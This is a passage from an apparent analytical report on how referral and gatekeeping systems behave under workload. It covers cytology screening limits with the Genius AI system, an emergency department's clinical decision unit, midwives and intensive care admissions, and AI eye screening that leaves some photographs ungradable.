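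New York has been stricter than the federal government, with a limit of 80 cervical slides a day, or up to 96 for cytologists with their director's written approval. A change to state law ended the registration of cytologists in December 2024 but kept the workload standard, according to the Wadsworth Center, the state's public health laboratory. In August 2026, the New York State Department of Health's *Specialty Requirements by Category* (2026) proposed raising the limit to 100 for everyone.

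### How a machine-assisted slide counts

Some machines select parts of a slide for the cytologist to examine. If she looks only at those parts and finds nothing, the case counts as half a slide, according to CAP Today's *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers*. If she sees an abnormality and then reads the whole slide, the case counts as one and a half slides.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applied similar arithmetic to Genius, an AI system made by Hologic. Genius scans the slide and shows the cytologist a gallery of the most relevant cells. The AI makes no diagnosis. Hologic's *Genius Digital Diagnostics System with the Genius Cervical AI Algorithm* (2024) instructs her to review the entire gallery and to examine the glass slide under a microscope if she remains uncertain. A gallery review counts as half a slide and the glass slide adds one more, so her daily maximum is

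N = 100 / (0.5 + u)

where u is the share of cases that she also reads on glass. She may review 200 cases if she never uses the microscope, 166 if she uses it for 10%, and 142 if she uses it for 20%. This is sensible in that the limit tightens automatically when more cases are uncertain. But it also puts a price on doubt, because each check under the microscope uses up the allowance for two other cases. A cytologist close to her limit has a reason to feel sure.

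The evidence for the 200-case limit is thin. FDA's *Evaluation of Automatic Class III Designation for Genius Digital Diagnostics System* reports on 12 cytologists who each read about 490 cases. Their median times ranged from 46 to 148 seconds per case, and the faster readers were no less accurate. But a skilled cytologist may be both fast and accurate, so comparing different people doesn't show what happens when one person speeds up. The cytologists also worked on the study only part of the time, so it cannot show how accurate they would be on the 200th case of a day. More than 30% of the study's cases were abnormal, compared with about 6% in an ordinary laboratory, so the prevalence effect would probably make them miss a larger share of abnormal cases in routine work.

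Some specialists consider the limits for machine-assisted reading too high. Recommendations published in CAP Today would limit a laboratory's average to 70 slides per cytologist a day, using the same half-slide counting. That would allow 140 machine-assisted cases if none needed a full reading.

### More uncertain results with AI

The first evidence from routine use suggests that AI-assisted reading increases the number of uncertain results. *Enhancing efficiency and improving turnaround time* (Weatherhead, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compared the 18 months before a large Texas laboratory adopted Genius with the eight months afterwards. Before Genius, the laboratory used an older Hologic machine that selects 22 areas of each slide.

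| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| ASC-US results | 3.0% | 4.1% |
| Cases per cytologist per day | 74.5 | 94.7 |
| Pathologist reviews per day | 106.0 | 145.3 |
| Reviews per pathologist per day | 24.5 | 47.3 |

Cytologists read about the same total number of cases with fewer people on duty. Their average was still far below 200, so the federal limit hardly constrained them. But the number of pathologist reviews rose by 37%, and with fewer pathologists on duty, the load on each one nearly doubled. The 100-slide limit doesn't cap these second-stage reviews, because pathologists don't have to count slides that someone has already examined.

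*Impact of the Genius Digital Diagnostics System on workflow and accuracy* (Murphy, Weatherhead and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier experiment at the same laboratory, in which two pairs of cytologists and pathologists read 1,500 cases with both systems. With Genius, cytologists took about half as long per case, but 247 cases went to a pathologist instead of 153. Each pathologist review took 36 seconds instead of 55, so pathologists' total time stayed at roughly two and a half hours, and all the savings came from the cytologists' stage. At those speeds, the doubled caseload in the later study would take a pathologist 28 minutes a day instead of 22, which is probably manageable.

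Weatherhead and colleagues describe the additional uncertain results as improved detection, but they did not check biopsies to confirm that the results reflected real disease. ASC-US results rose by 36%, low-grade lesions by 25% and the more serious categories by 14%, so the growth was greatest where the diagnosis is least certain. In the experiment, readers using Genius agreed with the original report on eight more abnormal cases than readers using the older system, but on 58 fewer negative ones. The original reports came from the laboratory's usual process, so this comparison may favour the older system. Both studies have co-authors from Hologic.

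Neither monitoring rule would flag the change, because 4.1% is below the 5% ceiling and the ASC/SIL ratio stayed well under 3. But the rise means about eight more ASC-US results a day. If half of those women have HPV, as in ALTS, about four more a day need a colposcopy. The clinics that perform the colposcopies don't share the laboratory's savings.

### A disease that allows waiting

All these arrangements depend on how slowly cervical cancer develops. Only 0.1% to 0.2% of women with ASC-US have invasive cancer, and precancer usually takes years to become dangerous, so women in the holding state can live normally for six months until the next smear. In the Texas laboratory, an ASC-US report took about a day longer than a negative one, before and after the laboratory introduced the AI. An extra day hardly matters for a smear, but it could be fatal for a patient with a collapsed lung.

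## Hospital records: emergency and maternity staff under load

Staff in an emergency department or a delivery unit have to decide within hours, while more patients keep arriving, whereas a smear can wait another day. Several research teams have used hospital records to study which patients these staff refer and how that changes when they are busy. The gatekeepers in these studies are doctors and midwives, and no AI is involved.

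### A unit for unclear cases

*Gatekeeping, Fast and Slow* (Freeman, Robinson and Scholtes, 2021) analysed over 300,000 visits to the emergency department of a UK hospital. In many emergency departments, a doctor must either admit a patient to a ward or send the patient home. At this hospital, the doctor could also send an unclear case, such as a man with unexplained chest pain, to a *clinical decision unit* next door. The unit had eight beds and six seats. Patients could stay for up to about 24 hours while staff observed them and ran more tests, and a consultant, the most senior grade of doctor, then decided whether to admit them. Sending a patient to the unit is an undecided outcome, with observation as the holding state and the consultant as the reviewer.

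Doctors sent 9.9% of patients to the unit. The consultants admitted 35% of these to a ward and sent the rest home. The median stay was between four and five hours in both groups.

Freeman and colleagues inferred errors from what happened after each decision, without rereading the patients' notes. They counted an *unnecessary admission* when a patient left the ward within 24 hours without any recorded treatment or procedure, and a *wrongful discharge* when a patient came back within seven days with the same category of diagnosis and was admitted. By these definitions, 4.34% of visits ended in an unnecessary admission and 0.71% in a wrongful discharge.

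Both definitions are crude. A doctor who admits the man with chest pain and learns the next morning that his heart is fine may have done the right thing, but the admission still counts as unnecessary. If a patient goes home and dies there, or goes to another hospital, the discharge doesn't count as wrongful. The hospital learns of a missed illness only if the patient returns, which is another case of selective feedback.

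The definition of an unnecessary admission also favours the unit. A five-hour stay there that ends with the patient going home counts as a correct decision, whereas the same stay on a ward counts as an error. The definition explains only part of the unit's advantage, though, because patients whose ward admission turned out to be unnecessary stayed for a median of 15.5 hours. Freeman and colleagues estimate that the unit saved the equivalent of about 2.4 ward beds, even if it did nothing for the patients who later went to a ward anyway. This assumes that everyone who went home from the unit would otherwise have been on a ward.

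### Correcting for the difficulty of referred cases

Of the patients who passed through the unit, 5.06% had an unnecessary admission and 1.05% a wrongful discharge, compared with 4.26% and 0.68% of the others. These higher rates don't necessarily mean the unit is useless or harmful, because doctors are supposed to send difficult cases there, and those patients would probably have had more errors anywhere. Adjusting for recorded factors such as age and diagnosis only partly solves this problem, because doctors also react to things that nobody records, such as how ill a patient looks.

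Freeman and colleagues therefore looked for something that changes who goes to the unit but is unrelated to how ill the patients are, which economists call an *instrumental variable*. One was how often the patient's doctor used the unit. Suppose two similar women arrive with chest pain, and one sees a doctor who often uses the unit while the other sees a doctor who rarely does. The department assigned patients to doctors more or less in rotation, so chance largely determined which woman went to the unit, and comparing many such patients shows the unit's effect. The other was how full the unit was, because doctors sent fewer patients when it was congested.

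The team then estimated two linked equations together, one for referral and one for error, which allowed unrecorded factors to affect both. The estimates confirmed that the patients in the unit were more prone to error than their records suggested. Without the unit, about 11.1% of them would have had an unnecessary admission instead of 5.1%, and 3.1% a wrongful discharge instead of 1.1%. Across all patients, the estimates are as follows:

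| Who goes to the unit | Unnecessary admissions | Wrongful discharges |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9%, chosen by doctors (what happened) | 4.34% | 0.71% |
| Nobody | 4.96% | 0.92% |
| 9.9%, chosen at random | 4.68% | 0.86% |
| The 25% at highest risk of unnecessary admission | 2.66% | no estimate |
| Everybody | 2.17% | 0.28% |

So the unit prevented about 6 unnecessary admissions and 2 wrongful discharges per 1,000 visits. Random referral would have prevented fewer than half as many of each.

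The result for unnecessary admissions is more reliable than the one for wrongful discharges. When Freeman and colleagues repeated the analysis on about 70,000 patients, matching those who went to the unit with similar patients who did not, the effect on unnecessary admissions hardly changed, but the effect on wrongful discharges disappeared. They attribute this to the small number of wrongful discharges in that sample, only 662, and leave wrongful discharges out of their later calculations. That seems right, but it means the hospital can be fairly confident that the unit saves beds and less confident that it keeps people from going home too early.

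The instruments also have a weakness, because doctors who often use the unit may be more careful, and their patients would then do better wherever they were sent. The team adjusted for each doctor's past error rates, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

### Who benefits from a second look

The team also used the records to predict each patient's risk of an unnecessary admission and divided the patients into four equal groups:

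| Predicted risk | Share sent to the unit | Unnecessary admissions if nobody went | Unnecessary admissions if everybody went |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1.6% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Low to medium | 9.9% | 0.7% | 0.8% |
| Medium to high | 17.6% | 5.0% | 2.2% |
| High | 10.4% | 14.0% | 4.8% |

Half of all patients got no benefit from the unit. It may have harmed those at low risk, but this estimate comes from only 33 unnecessary admissions through the unit, and Freeman and colleagues warn against reading much into it. A system that refers cases it could have decided easily therefore wastes places and may also do harm.

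Doctors referred a smaller share of the highest-risk group than of the group below it, so they seem to have missed some patients who would have benefited. But they chose well within the highest-risk group. The patients they referred had their risk cut by an estimated 15 percentage points, compared with 9 for the group as a whole. This suggests that the doctors noticed something missing from the records, and that a risk score would work better alongside their judgement than in place of it. Freeman and colleagues suggest using a prediction model to help doctors choose whom to refer.

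Extra time is probably not the only reason the unit helped. The team found 576 patients who had passed through both the department and the unit within four hours, and matched them with patients who had spent as long in the department alone. Of those who went through the unit, 1.2% were admitted unnecessarily, compared with 3.3% of the others. The evidence is weak because this is a difference of about 7 patients against 19, but it fits the team's other explanations that a consultant always makes the final decision in the unit and that staff there expect to send most people home. An organisation that allows more time for undecided cases but doesn't add a senior reviewer may benefit less.

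### Taking staff from the first stage

The nurses and doctors in the unit could have worked in the main department instead, where they would have shortened the queue. A fair test therefore compares having the unit with moving its staff to the main department.

Freeman and colleagues estimate that closing the unit and moving its resources to the main department would have increased that department's capacity by about 20%. Less crowding would have cut unnecessary admissions from 4.96% to 4.77%. The actual rate with the unit open was lower, at 4.34%, so in this hospital the second stage was a better use of the staff. This advantage depends almost entirely on referring the right patients. With random referral, the rate would have been 4.68%, hardly better than the merged department's 4.77%.

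They also estimate that if the unit grew to take the 25% of patients at highest risk, the main department would lose about 26% of its capacity, and the extra crowding would add 0.24 percentage points to the rate of unnecessary admissions. The overall rate would still fall to 2.90%, a third below the actual figure.

This estimate is probably too optimistic. It assumes that the hospital could identify exactly those patients and that the unit would work as well at more than twice its size. One consultant looked after the unit while also working a normal shift in the department, and she might not have been able to give 25% of all patients the attention she gave 9.9%. The hospital would have to enlarge the unit in steps and check the error rates after each one.

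### Dumping areas

Doctors can also use such a unit to get rid of patients. Freeman and colleagues cite a 1995 warning that observation units may become "dumping areas" for people who should have been admitted or discharged. To guard against this, the hospital required a consultant to agree to each transfer and barred ward managers from using the unit for their own overflow. The referring doctor also had to fill in the full set of hospital admission papers, which made referral a nuisance.

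But England's four-hour target also created a strong temptation to move patients to the unit, because doing so stopped the clock. The target required 95% of patients to leave the emergency department within four hours of arrival, and a hospital that missed it paid £200 for each late patient. Two-thirds of all transfers took place in the half hour before the deadline.

This does not prove that doctors were dumping patients, because a doctor who is still unsure after three and a half hours has a good reason to use the unit. But some transfers had more to do with space than with doubt. When the department was crowded, the doctor in charge occasionally moved patients who were only waiting for test results.

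The same thing could easily happen with an automated system. If a service has to handle 95% of cases within an hour, and a referred case no longer counts towards the target, staff can meet the target by referring whatever is about to run late. It would be safer to keep timing each case until somebody makes the final decision.

### What crowding does to the doctor's decision

Freeman and colleagues compared a very quiet department with a very crowded one, two standard deviations below and above the average. They estimated the two error rates as if the unit did not exist, to see how crowding affects doctors who must decide for themselves.

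| | Quiet | Crowded | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients sent to the unit | 8.53% | 11.49% | +34.7% |
| Unnecessary admissions, without the unit | 4.37% | 5.56% | +27.1% |
| Wrongful discharges, without the unit | 0.80% | 0.67% | −17.2% |

When crowded, doctors became more cautious and sent more patients both to the unit and to the wards, rather than simply making more mistakes of every kind. One doctor at the hospital explained the attitude: "No one has ever been sued for admitting a patient to the hospital." The motive cannot have been to save paperwork, because admitting a patient took more of it than discharging one.

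Freeman and colleagues say that the doctors overcompensated for having less information. Whether that is fair depends on how harmful each error is. Crowding added about nine unnecessary admissions for every wrongful discharge it prevented. If a wrongful discharge is more than nine times as harmful as an unnecessary admission, the doctors did less harm when it was crowded than when it was quiet, at least until the wards filled up.

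Lack of time seems to explain the effect better than stress does. In a crowded department, patients wait longer for their first examination, which leaves less of the four hours for tests. When the team measured crowding in the hour before each patient left, instead of the hour after arrival, the effect on unnecessary admissions shrank by more than two-thirds and the effect on wrongful discharges vanished. Kremer and de Véricourt's laboratory participants did not take shortcuts readily enough when the queue was long. Unlike those participants, the emergency doctors had a deadline, which may have forced them to take shortcuts.

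Patients may also differ on crowded days. Freeman and colleagues assume that serious illness occurs at random and that the extra people on busy days are mostly worried but fairly healthy. If those people are also harder to diagnose in ways the records don't show, some of the rise in unnecessary admissions would be due to the patients rather than the crowding.

### Midwives with too many patients

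In *Gatekeepers at Work* (2016), Freeman, Savva and Scholtes had already found a similar pattern in 16,355 births in the delivery unit of a large UK teaching hospital between 2008 and 2013. A midwife looks after each mother and delivers the baby if all goes well. Otherwise, she refers the mother to a doctor, who may use forceps or a vacuum pump or perform an emergency caesarean. The midwives earned a fixed salary, so the incentives in Shumsky and Pinker's model of gatekeepers' pay did not apply.

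A busy midwife can reduce her work either by referring a mother to a doctor, who then takes over much of it, or by cutting back on the services she provides. The team's example of such a service is the epidural, an injection in the lower back that blocks labour pain. It requires an anaesthetist, and the midwife has to stay with the mother for at least half an hour afterwards and then check on her regularly.

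Freeman and colleagues measured workload as the number of other patients per midwife in the three hours before each birth. They treated a case as complex if the hospital had induced labour with drugs and as simpler if labour had started on its own.

| | 0.39 patients per midwife | 1.90 patients per midwife | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex cases: delivery by a doctor | 37.1% | 42.3% | +14.2% |
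| Simpler cases: epidural | 32.0% | 22.8% | −28.8% |
| Simpler cases: delivery by a doctor | 39.6% | 35.8% | −9.6% |

(The two groups of mothers differed in other ways, so the figures are comparable across each row but not between rows.)

So midwives under pressure passed more of the complex cases to doctors and gave less pain relief in the simpler ones. The fall in doctors' deliveries among simpler cases seems to be a side effect of the reduced pain relief, because an epidural makes a mother about 19 percentage points more likely to need a doctor.

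Across all births, workload had no detectable effect on referrals, because the rise in one group cancelled the fall in the other. A manager who watched only the total referral rate would have concluded that the midwives worked the same way on quiet and busy days. Anyone who monitors a referral system should therefore split the rate by type of case.

The epidural result is statistically very strong, but the referral result is weaker. Given the standard error, the rise of 5 percentage points could be anything from about 1 to about 10. Another possible explanation for the rise is that care gets worse when midwives are stretched, so more mothers really do need a doctor. Freeman and colleagues think this unlikely, because babies' health scores were no lower at busy times and mothers did not stay in hospital longer. But they also report that severe tears became more common as workload rose, so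 the explanation remains possible.

These data also can't show which rate was right, because they record what the staff did and what it cost but not what each mother needed. Mothers may have had unnecessary interventions from doctors at busy times or unnecessary epidurals at quiet times, or they may have gone without pain relief they badly wanted.

### When the receiving unit is full

Referral rises with the gatekeeper's workload only if somebody is available to take the patient. In the maternity study, a mother was about 10 percentage points less likely to have a doctor deliver her baby if another patient was in the operating theatre at the time of the birth. That drop is nearly twice the difference between midwives with light and heavy workloads.

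Referrals to intensive care can fall sharply when units are busy. Kim, Chan and colleagues (2015), in *ICU Admission Control*, examined about 70,000 patients who entered 15 hospitals through the emergency department. When an intensive care unit's occupancy was in the top 5% of its usual range, a patient who needed a place was 53% less likely to get one. The admission rate fell for patients at every level of severity.

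When Kim and colleagues used a lower cut-off, such as the top 10% or 25%, the difference was much smaller, and for some groups of patients it disappeared. Doctors apparently admitted patients much as usual until the unit was almost full, then admitted far fewer. The queue-aware rules from the theory section would restrict admissions earlier and more gradually, because each occupied bed makes it more likely that the next very sick patient will find none free.

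Some of the patients refused intensive care during busy periods would have benefited from it, and refusing them often created more work for the hospital later. Kim and colleagues used the busy periods as an instrument, along with factors such as recent discharges from the unit. They estimate that a place in intensive care shortened the hospital stay by 33% and made a later emergency move from a ward to intensive care 77% less likely. It also appeared to reduce readmissions to hospital by 32%, though this result is less certain.

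They found no effect on deaths, but intensive care may still save lives. Doctors told the team that they would find a place for any patient whom intensive care could clearly save, however full the unit was. Because such patients were admitted at busy and quiet times alike, comparing the two times can't show how intensive care affected them.

Choosing patients better may save more than adding capacity. In a simulation of a hospital with 21 intensive care beds, Kim and colleagues replaced the doctors' practice with the best rule based on recorded data. The rule saved about $1.9 million a year, roughly five times what one extra bed would save before its running costs. It did worse than the doctors on some outcomes because it ignored what they could see at the bedside. A rule that also used this information more than tripled the savings. The emergency doctors who picked the right high-risk patients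 for the decision unit could likewise see things that the records left out.

### Making room by discharging early

A full unit can also make room by moving patients out. *An Econometric Analysis of Patient Flows in the Cardiac Intensive Care Unit* (Kc and Terwiesch, 2012) found that patients were more likely to leave early when the unit was full, and that those who left early were more likely to return. Kim and colleagues repeated the analysis with their own data and found that congestion shortened stays after planned surgery by 12% on average, but they found no such effect for patients from the emergency department. So a hospital may turn emergency patients away from a full unit while moving surgical patients out early.

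Whether early discharge frees capacity depends on how many patients return. Suppose a normal stay is three days, a full unit cuts it by 12% (0.36 days), and a patient who has to come back stays for five days. If early discharge raises the chance of a return by 5 percentage points, the returns use up 0.25 days per patient and the unit gains a little capacity. If it raises the chance by 10 points, they use up 0.5 days and the unit ends up fuller than before.

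Kc and Terwiesch found that early discharge freed capacity when the patients were less severely ill, but that returns among the sickest patients reduced the capacity available at peak times. A review desk that rushes its cases faces the same trade-off, so if it rushes any, they should be the ones least likely to come back.

### Surges that grow on the way to the reviewer

If busy gatekeepers refer a larger share of their cases, reviewers get a bigger surge than the gatekeepers did. The earlier example had 1,000 cases a day, a referral rate of 8% and a reviewer who could clear 105 cases a day. If 1,200 cases arrive one day and the rate stays at 8%, she gets 96 referrals and can just clear them. If the rate also rises by a third, as it did between the quiet and the crowded emergency department, she gets 128 and falls behind by 23. A manager who plans for the average referral rate will therefore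 have too few reviewers on busy days.

Handover work also grows. The emergency department averages about 205 adult visits a day, so the rise from 8.5% to 11.5% sends about six more patients a day to the decision unit. A nurse needs about 45 minutes to admit each one, which adds about four and a half hours of work a day.

Extra staff at the first stage can reduce such surges, particularly if they come only when needed. Freeman and colleagues calculated the cost of giving 95% of mothers in active labour their own midwife, up from 74%. Having ten midwives on duty at all times would add about £678,000 a year to the wage bill. Calling in extra midwives only at busy times would achieve the same for about £351,000, and would also make referral rates vary less. Freeman and colleagues call the on-call scheme purely hypothetical, since it assumes that a midwife is always available at the right moment,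 but even a rough version might be worthwhile.

Unlike a midwife, an automated gatekeeper doesn't fall behind with its work, so workload doesn't lead it to pass on difficult cases. With a fixed threshold, its referral rate changes only if the cases change. But when the reviewers' queue is long, the manager is under pressure to refer fewer cases, as the intensive care doctors did when their unit was full. The midwives' behaviour is more relevant to systems with two levels of human review, where a first-line reviewer has her own queue and may well escalate more cases to a specialist when it is long.

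None of these teams could assign patients at random to a crowded or a quiet hospital, and Kim and colleagues point out that allocating intensive care at random would be unethical. They also warn that congestion is a risky instrument, because a full hospital can slow a patient's recovery directly, whatever the admission decision. They therefore adjusted for how full each unit was during the patient's stay, which required unusually detailed records. The operator of an automated system can more easily refer a random half of the cases near the threshold, in busy and quiet hours alike, follow up both halves, and measure directly how much a review helps when reviewers are under load.

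## Eye screening: field studies of unreadable photographs

Many referrals in eye screening happen because the photograph is too dark or blurred to read, unlike those in the emergency department, where doctors referred patients whose illness was unclear.

Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels of the retina, at the back of the eye. This damage, called *diabetic retinopathy*, can cause blindness, but early treatment makes that much less likely. Screening programmes therefore photograph the retinas of people with diabetes, and a specialist or an AI system checks the photographs for blocked or leaking vessels.

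A dark patch can hide these signs, and a system that graded the image anyway might miss them and report a healthy eye. Developers therefore add a quality check, and a photograph that fails it gets the result "ungradable" instead of a diagnosis. The cut-off for this check works much like a confidence threshold. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google's system uses a cut-off chosen to favour accurate diagnosis, and that each institution could in principle choose its own.

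### Eleven clinics in Thailand

Thailand has about 4.5 million people with diabetes and 200 retinal specialists, and its health ministry aims to screen 60% of these people every year, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020). *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) reports that before AI, nurses emailed an ophthalmologist the photographs that looked normal, in batches covering several weeks. They typically got the results one to two weeks later. Google's system could in principle give a result in under ten minutes.

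The researchers visited 11 clinics regularly over eight months to watch nurses use the system and interview them. MIT Technology Review reports that the system rejected more than a fifth of the images. It had been trained on high-quality scans, but the nurses photographed dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. The clinics also had to upload every image, and several had slow connections. One nurse said that patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and that the clinic had screened only ten in the first two hours.

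The study's original rule required patients with rejected photographs to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. This was hard for people who had no car or could not easily take time off work. Nurses resented the rule, especially when they thought the photograph showed a healthy eye, and they sometimes spent time retaking or editing rejected images. Retaking a photograph is sensible, but editing one is riskier because a brightened image may pass the quality check without showing any more of the retina.

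The rule would also have given specialists a heavy workload if applied nationally. If Thailand met its 60% screening target and a fifth of the patients screened had to see a retinal specialist because of a bad photograph, each specialist would have about eleven such visits every working day.

The team changed the rule for ungradable images during the study. *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020) explains that eye specialists began to review these images alongside the patient's medical records, and the patient travelled only if the specialists thought it necessary. This still takes some of a specialist's time, but it spares many patients the journey.

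### What the accuracy studies left out

An accuracy study can easily miss all of this. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019), an earlier test on Thai screening data, analysed 25,326 images, all of them gradable, so rejected photographs could not affect its results.

Ruamviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022), in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, tested the system on 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary care sites, with retina specialists checking every image as a safeguard. The system found 91.4% of the patients with sight-threatening disease, compared with 84.8% for the specialists, at almost the same specificity. The clinics referred 31.5% of patients, but this figure combines retinopathy, swelling in the centre of the retina, ungradable images and poor eyesight, so a health ministry can't use it to decide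 whether to buy better lamps or train more specialists.

*Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy* (Yuan and Lee, 2022), a commentary on this trial, calls several supposed benefits of the AI "implied but unproven". One is that the AI judges whether an image is readable more objectively than hurried staff do.

The fieldwork also has limitations. Interviews can show that some patients struggled to make the trip, but not how many never went. They also can't show whether nurses were right to think that rejected photographs showed healthy eyes. The clinics were in only two provinces. Beede worked for the company that made the system, which may have made nurses more polite about it, or more eager to complain to someone who could fix it.

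### A second attempt, with eye drops

Some systems have a built-in procedure for bad photographs. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) tested IDx-DR, the first AI system the FDA authorised to make a diagnosis without a clinician checking it. Staff at ten American primary care sites took the photographs after four hours of training. If the system rejected the images, staff could try twice more. If those attempts failed, the patient received drops to widen the pupils, which lets in more light, and staff had three further attempts.

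The first attempt failed for about 320 of the 852 patients in this analysis. Simply retaking the photograph solved the problem for roughly 30% of them, and eye drops solved it for another 60%. That left 33 patients, 4% of the total, without a result.

Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*, object that only eye-care providers can give the drops, so needing them defeats the purpose of screening in primary care. The IDx-DR trial did use drops there, so the obstacle may be liability and routine practice more than staff ability. Their own system, AEYE-DS, needs one photograph per eye instead of two. In three trials with the same sequence of retakes and drops, it produced a result for about 99% of patients, and 88% to 90% did not need drops. Several authors work for the manufacturer.

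Rates in ordinary clinics are much higher. Brant and colleagues sampled 4,537 images from an Indian programme that had used Google's system to screen more than 600,000 people. The system could not grade 20.9% of the images for retinopathy. Staff there also made up to three attempts per eye and used drops if all three failed. Some of the sampled images may have been taken before the drops, so the share of patients who left without a result could be lower than 20.9%.

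*Customizing AI‐based screening with real‐world data* (Poschkamp, Kantz and colleagues, 2025) reports that IDx-DR rejected the photographs of 25.5% of patients at a German diabetes centre that used no pupil-dilating drops. Another 7.8% had too few photographs or none. A second system, RetCAD, flagged only 7.0% of patients for poor quality in the same set of photographs. Whether a photograph counts as unreadable therefore depends partly on its quality and partly on the software's cut-off.

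A more tolerant system is not necessarily better. With its standard settings, RetCAD would have missed 13 patients with severe retinopathy, while IDx-DR would have missed 2. When Poschkamp and colleagues lowered RetCAD's threshold for referral, it would have missed only 2 and sent 766 patients to an ophthalmologist, compared with 900 for IDx-DR. They chose that threshold using the same patients, so other clinics should expect somewhat worse results.

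### How to count patients without a result

IDx-DR's sensitivity depends heavily on how researchers count patients who got no result. The table covers patients with more than mild retinopathy, the level at which the system should refer them. Its last two columns combine the counts and percentages that the two teams published.

| | American trial, drops if needed | German centre, no drops |
|---|---|---|
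| Patients with more than mild retinopathy | 208 | 313 |
| Detected by IDx-DR | 173 | 165 |
| No result | 10 | 130 |
| Sensitivity if those without a result are left out | 87% | 90% |
| Sensitivity if they count as missed | 83% | 53% |
| Sensitivity if they count as found | 88% | 94% |

The method of counting patients without a result hardly matters in the American trial, where only 4% had none after retakes and dilating drops. At the German centre, the same product looks excellent or very poor depending on the method. Many studies leave these patients out. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Automated Diabetic Retinopathy Image Assessment Software*, for instance, excluded 84 patients whose images IDx-DR could not read and another 21 whose images RetCAD could not read, then reported a sensitivity of 99.3% for IDx-DR.

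Patients without a result were not at lower risk than other patients, although the Thai nurses suspected they were unusually healthy. Leaving them out would do less harm if that were true. At the German centre, 23% of patients without a result had more than mild retinopathy, compared with 16% of those with one. In the American trial, the figures were 30% and 24%, though the 30% represents only 10 of 33 patients. The nurses were probably right that most of these trips would turn up nothing serious.

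Of the 900 patients whom IDx-DR would have sent to an ophthalmologist in Germany, 571 (63%) would have gone because they had no result. About 440 of them did not have retinopathy serious enough to need referral. If the centre could get good photographs of all 571, and IDx-DR were as accurate for these patients as for the others, referrals would fall from 900 to about 520 with no change to the software.

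### Whether referred patients go

Counting patients without a result as found assumes that they all attend the next examination. Many don't, even when the system has detected disease.

In a Rwandan trial described in *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management*, the AI screened 827 people, and 275 met the referral criteria. The researchers randomly assigned these 275 people to hear the AI's result immediately or to receive advice later, after human grading. Attendance was 51.5% with the immediate result and 39.6% with the delayed one. *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment* includes an American study of adults in which 99 of 279 patients (35.5%) in the AI group attended within three months, compared with 14 of 117 (12%) in the control group. This comparison was not randomised, so the groups may have differed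 in other ways.

An immediate result therefore seems to help, but even in the best of these groups, only about half the patients went. Attendance was somewhat higher in ACCESS, a randomised trial of American children and teenagers. *The AI-Augmented Ophthalmologist for chronic ocular diseases* reports that 64% of those with an abnormal AI result saw an eye-care provider, compared with 22% of the control group, which received an ordinary referral and some education.

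A patient with an unreadable photograph may behave more like the control group, since she is also told to see a specialist although nobody has found anything wrong with her eyes. If only 22% of the German patients without a result attended, and only those who attended counted as detected, the sensitivity would fall from 94% to 62%. This is a guess about a different population, so a programme should measure attendance separately for patients with unreadable photographs and those with suspected disease.

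Some clinics don't know how many of their referred patients attend follow-up. An American pilot of remote eye screening, *Eye and Systemic Disease Management Changes After Teleophthalmology Screening in Primary Care*, found no documented follow-up status for a considerable proportion of them. Telephoning patients a month later is a cheap remedy, and *Barriers and Determinants of Referral Adherence in AI-Enabled Diabetic Retinopathy Screening* used it in northern India. Poor attendance is not always the patient's choice, since specialist care may not be available after the referral, as Yuan and Lee point out.

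### Separate routes for bad photographs and difficult diagnoses

The northern Indian team sent patients with unreadable photographs and patients with suspected disease to the same district hospital. This is simple, and it is safe if everyone attends. But a black image needs a retake, and a retinal specialist who repeats failed photographs has less time for patients who need her judgement.

A human reader can read some of the images that the AI rejects, but how many depends on the clinic. In the Indian sample, human graders found 13.1% of images unreadable, so they could read at least 37% of those that the AI rejected. In Germany, an ophthalmologist could read the photographs of 1,217 patients and IDx-DR those of 1,145, so a human reader would have helped much less than dilating drops. A clinic can find out how much a reader would help by asking a local one to grade a hundred rejected photographs.

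The reader also needs enough training. One Thai nurse told Beede and colleagues that she could recognise an abnormal image but did not know "what to call it". That skill may be enough to decide whether a blurred photograph needs a specialist's attention, but the nurses' skills varied. In *Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Primary Care Real Practice*, primary care doctors who read photographs themselves referred 34.5% of patients, although they suspected retinopathy in only 13.6%. They referred some of the other patients for different reasons, but a cautious local reader could easily recreate the overload.

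*Deep learning detection of diabetic retinopathy in Scotland's diabetic eye screening programme* describes software that sorts cases into "gradable with no retinopathy" and "manual grading required". Unreadable and suspicious images still go into the same category, but a person reviews them on a screen before any hospital referral, so patients don't have to travel just because the software could not read an image.

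When a photograph is unreadable, a sensible order is to retake it, then try pupil-dilating drops, then consult a reader with access to the patient's records, and only then send the patient to a specialist. Retakes are more useful if the system explains why the photograph failed. IDx-DR, for example, tells the operator whether the problem is the field of view or the image quality. If a nurse photographs 24 patients an hour and a fifth of them need one retake of two and a half minutes, retakes take up 12 minutes of every hour. Unless the clinic allows for that time, she will probably skip the retakes and refer the patients.

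The software should also report each eye separately. *Comparison of Validity and Reliability of Manual Consensus Grading vs. Automated AI*, a study in Oslo, used EyeArt, which could not analyse one eye alone and reported both as ungradable if either was. The researchers worked around this by uploading the same eye's images for both eyes. That is harmless in a study where everyone knows about it, but in routine care the report could appear to clear an eye that nobody had examined.

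Some photographs will stay unreadable whatever the clinic does. In the Indian sample, the AI could not grade 32.5% of images from people over 60, compared with 14.9% from younger people. Brant and colleagues suggest clouding in the eye and pupils that do not open fully as possible reasons. A patient whose photograph is still unreadable after dilating drops may well have a cataract, so it is worth having a specialist examine her.

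## Bank enforcement files: alerts limited to fit the staff

A bank that limits how many alerts its software raises may never find out which customers it failed to check, whereas an eye clinic knows which photographs its software could not read.

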